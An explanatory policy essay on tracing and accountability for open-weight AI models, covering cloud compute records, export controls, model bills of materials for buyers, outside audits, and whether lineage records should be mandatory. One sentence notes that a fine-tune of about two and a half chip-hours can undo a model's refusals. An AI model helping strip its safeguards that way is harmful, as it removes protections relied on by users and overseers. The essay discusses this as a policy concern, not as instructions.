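In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For compute rules, the natural chokepoint is whoever owns the chips. A cloud company can match the chip-hours on its invoices to a customer's name and payment details, but not normally to a model.

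A cloud company could refuse large jobs to customers who won't declare a parent model, or keep the records for officials to request. A duty that started at 19,000 H100-hours, roughly the EU's substitute threshold for those who modify models, would affect few customers. It would also miss the changes that worry people most. The small fine-tune described earlier, which can be enough to undo a model's refusals, takes about two and a half chip-hours, too little for a cloud company to distinguish from ordinary business.

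Other developers avoid these checks by owning their chips, splitting a job between providers or renting in another country. Direct controls on hardware can also fail. If Unemployment Labs is right, four Chinese developers gained access to Blackwell chips despite US restrictions on exporting them to China. An article in Just Security argues more broadly that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases and fine-tuning communities now span every continent.

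Keeping records adds little direct cost, since cloud companies already bill by the hour. The records would put customers at commercial risk, though, because the size and timing of a training run are commercially sensitive and the cloud company may be selling a rival model.

### What buyers can check

The hospital that installs D's quantised model can require by contract that D supply signed records back to A's, which no regulator currently demands, and can refuse to buy without them. Chang and colleagues list what such a model bill of materials could contain: base models, derivation methods, merges, main datasets, the models that generated synthetic data or scored answers, training services, licences, and anyone who can still access or update the model after it goes live. This list goes beyond what any law covered here requires, but a buyer can ask for it without a new statute.

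Chang and colleagues also explain why buyers should ask for this instead of a country of origin. A hospital that refused to buy from Chinese publishers would still accept a Nemotron model built on Qwen weights. It would reject a Qwen model running on its own servers, even though Alibaba could not access the hospital's data or update the model. The publisher's country is therefore a poor guide to the risk of either remote access or inherited flaws.

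Automating licence checks would also help. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses, and they report that it can solve 86.4% of the licence conflicts they found in applications. A purchasing department could run a similar tool before signing a contract.

Procurement requirements don't reach people who don't buy models, including hobbyists, users of free apps and people who want a model because it has no safeguards. They also depend on buyers insisting on them, and the experience with SBOMs was discouraging, since few organisations in ENISA's survey required them from their suppliers. Suppliers pay for the paperwork first and pass the cost on in their prices. This favours large vendors, who can spread the cost over many customers.

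### What auditors can check

Only an auditor with access to A's systems could test whether A's signed record is true, by comparing it with A's training logs, data stores and cluster accounts. Neither the hub nor the hospital can do this.

On 3 December the White House said that six American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

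A single audit of a base model would support the records of every model derived from it. However, the list of companies includes Meta and NVIDIA but not Alibaba, whose weights underlie 27 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. It is also unclear whether the auditors will examine compute or data. If the January standards cover only security and internal reporting, an audited company could still publish a wrong FLOP figure.

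An auditor can't stop a release. It can withhold its approval or report a problem, and what happens next depends on the company and the government. The audited company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be accommodating. Financial auditing manages the same conflict of interest with professional rules and liability that AI auditing doesn't yet have.

### Whether records should be mandatory

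The best argument for a mandate is that it would end the disadvantage that honest developers such as B now face. If every publisher had to file a record, failing to file would itself be a breach, and an official could act on it without first proving where E's weights came from. A mandate would also give the job of reporting compute to the developer that can do it most easily, since A knows its own compute and each of its descendants would have to guess.

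Opponents worry first about small developers. Software can do most of the paperwork, so liability is the more serious burden. A student who signs a statement that a dataset is properly licensed could be wrong through no fault of their own, because hosting sites often list the wrong licence. A sensible rule would require small publishers to state only what their tools recorded and let them write "unknown" for the rest. This would weaken the data records, but a truthful "unknown" is more useful than a confident guess.

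The second objection is that such rules discourage open releases. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that relying on closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers, while open weights let many more people find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. According to ComplexDiscovery, the letter urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", and one version listed 77 signatories. OpenAI and Google joined after the first version, while Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

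A lineage record would serve the letter's own purpose without restricting release. Outside researchers who find a flaw in a base model can warn the people who built on it only if they know who those people are. But a mandate could have a chilling effect on developers who have something to hide or fear a lawsuit. A company that trained on doubtful data might keep its next model closed, where outsiders can check even less. To avoid rewarding that choice, the duty would have to be the same for open and closed models. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, similarly argues that all models should face the same mandatory safety testing wherever they come from.

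The third objection is that if American and European hubs demanded records, publishers could move to hosts that don't. Some would, but a publisher who leaves Hugging Face gives up most of its audience, and officials and buyers would know to be careful with the hosts that accepted them. The objection also has less force for base models, because many of the best are already Chinese. For those models, it matters more whether Alibaba or DeepSeek would sign records for foreign customers. Brookings warns that banning Chinese open-weight models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. A records requirement that applied equally to Meta's models would be harder to portray as a trade barrier, and Alibaba would have a commercial reason to comply if it wanted hospitals and banks abroad to keep using Qwen.
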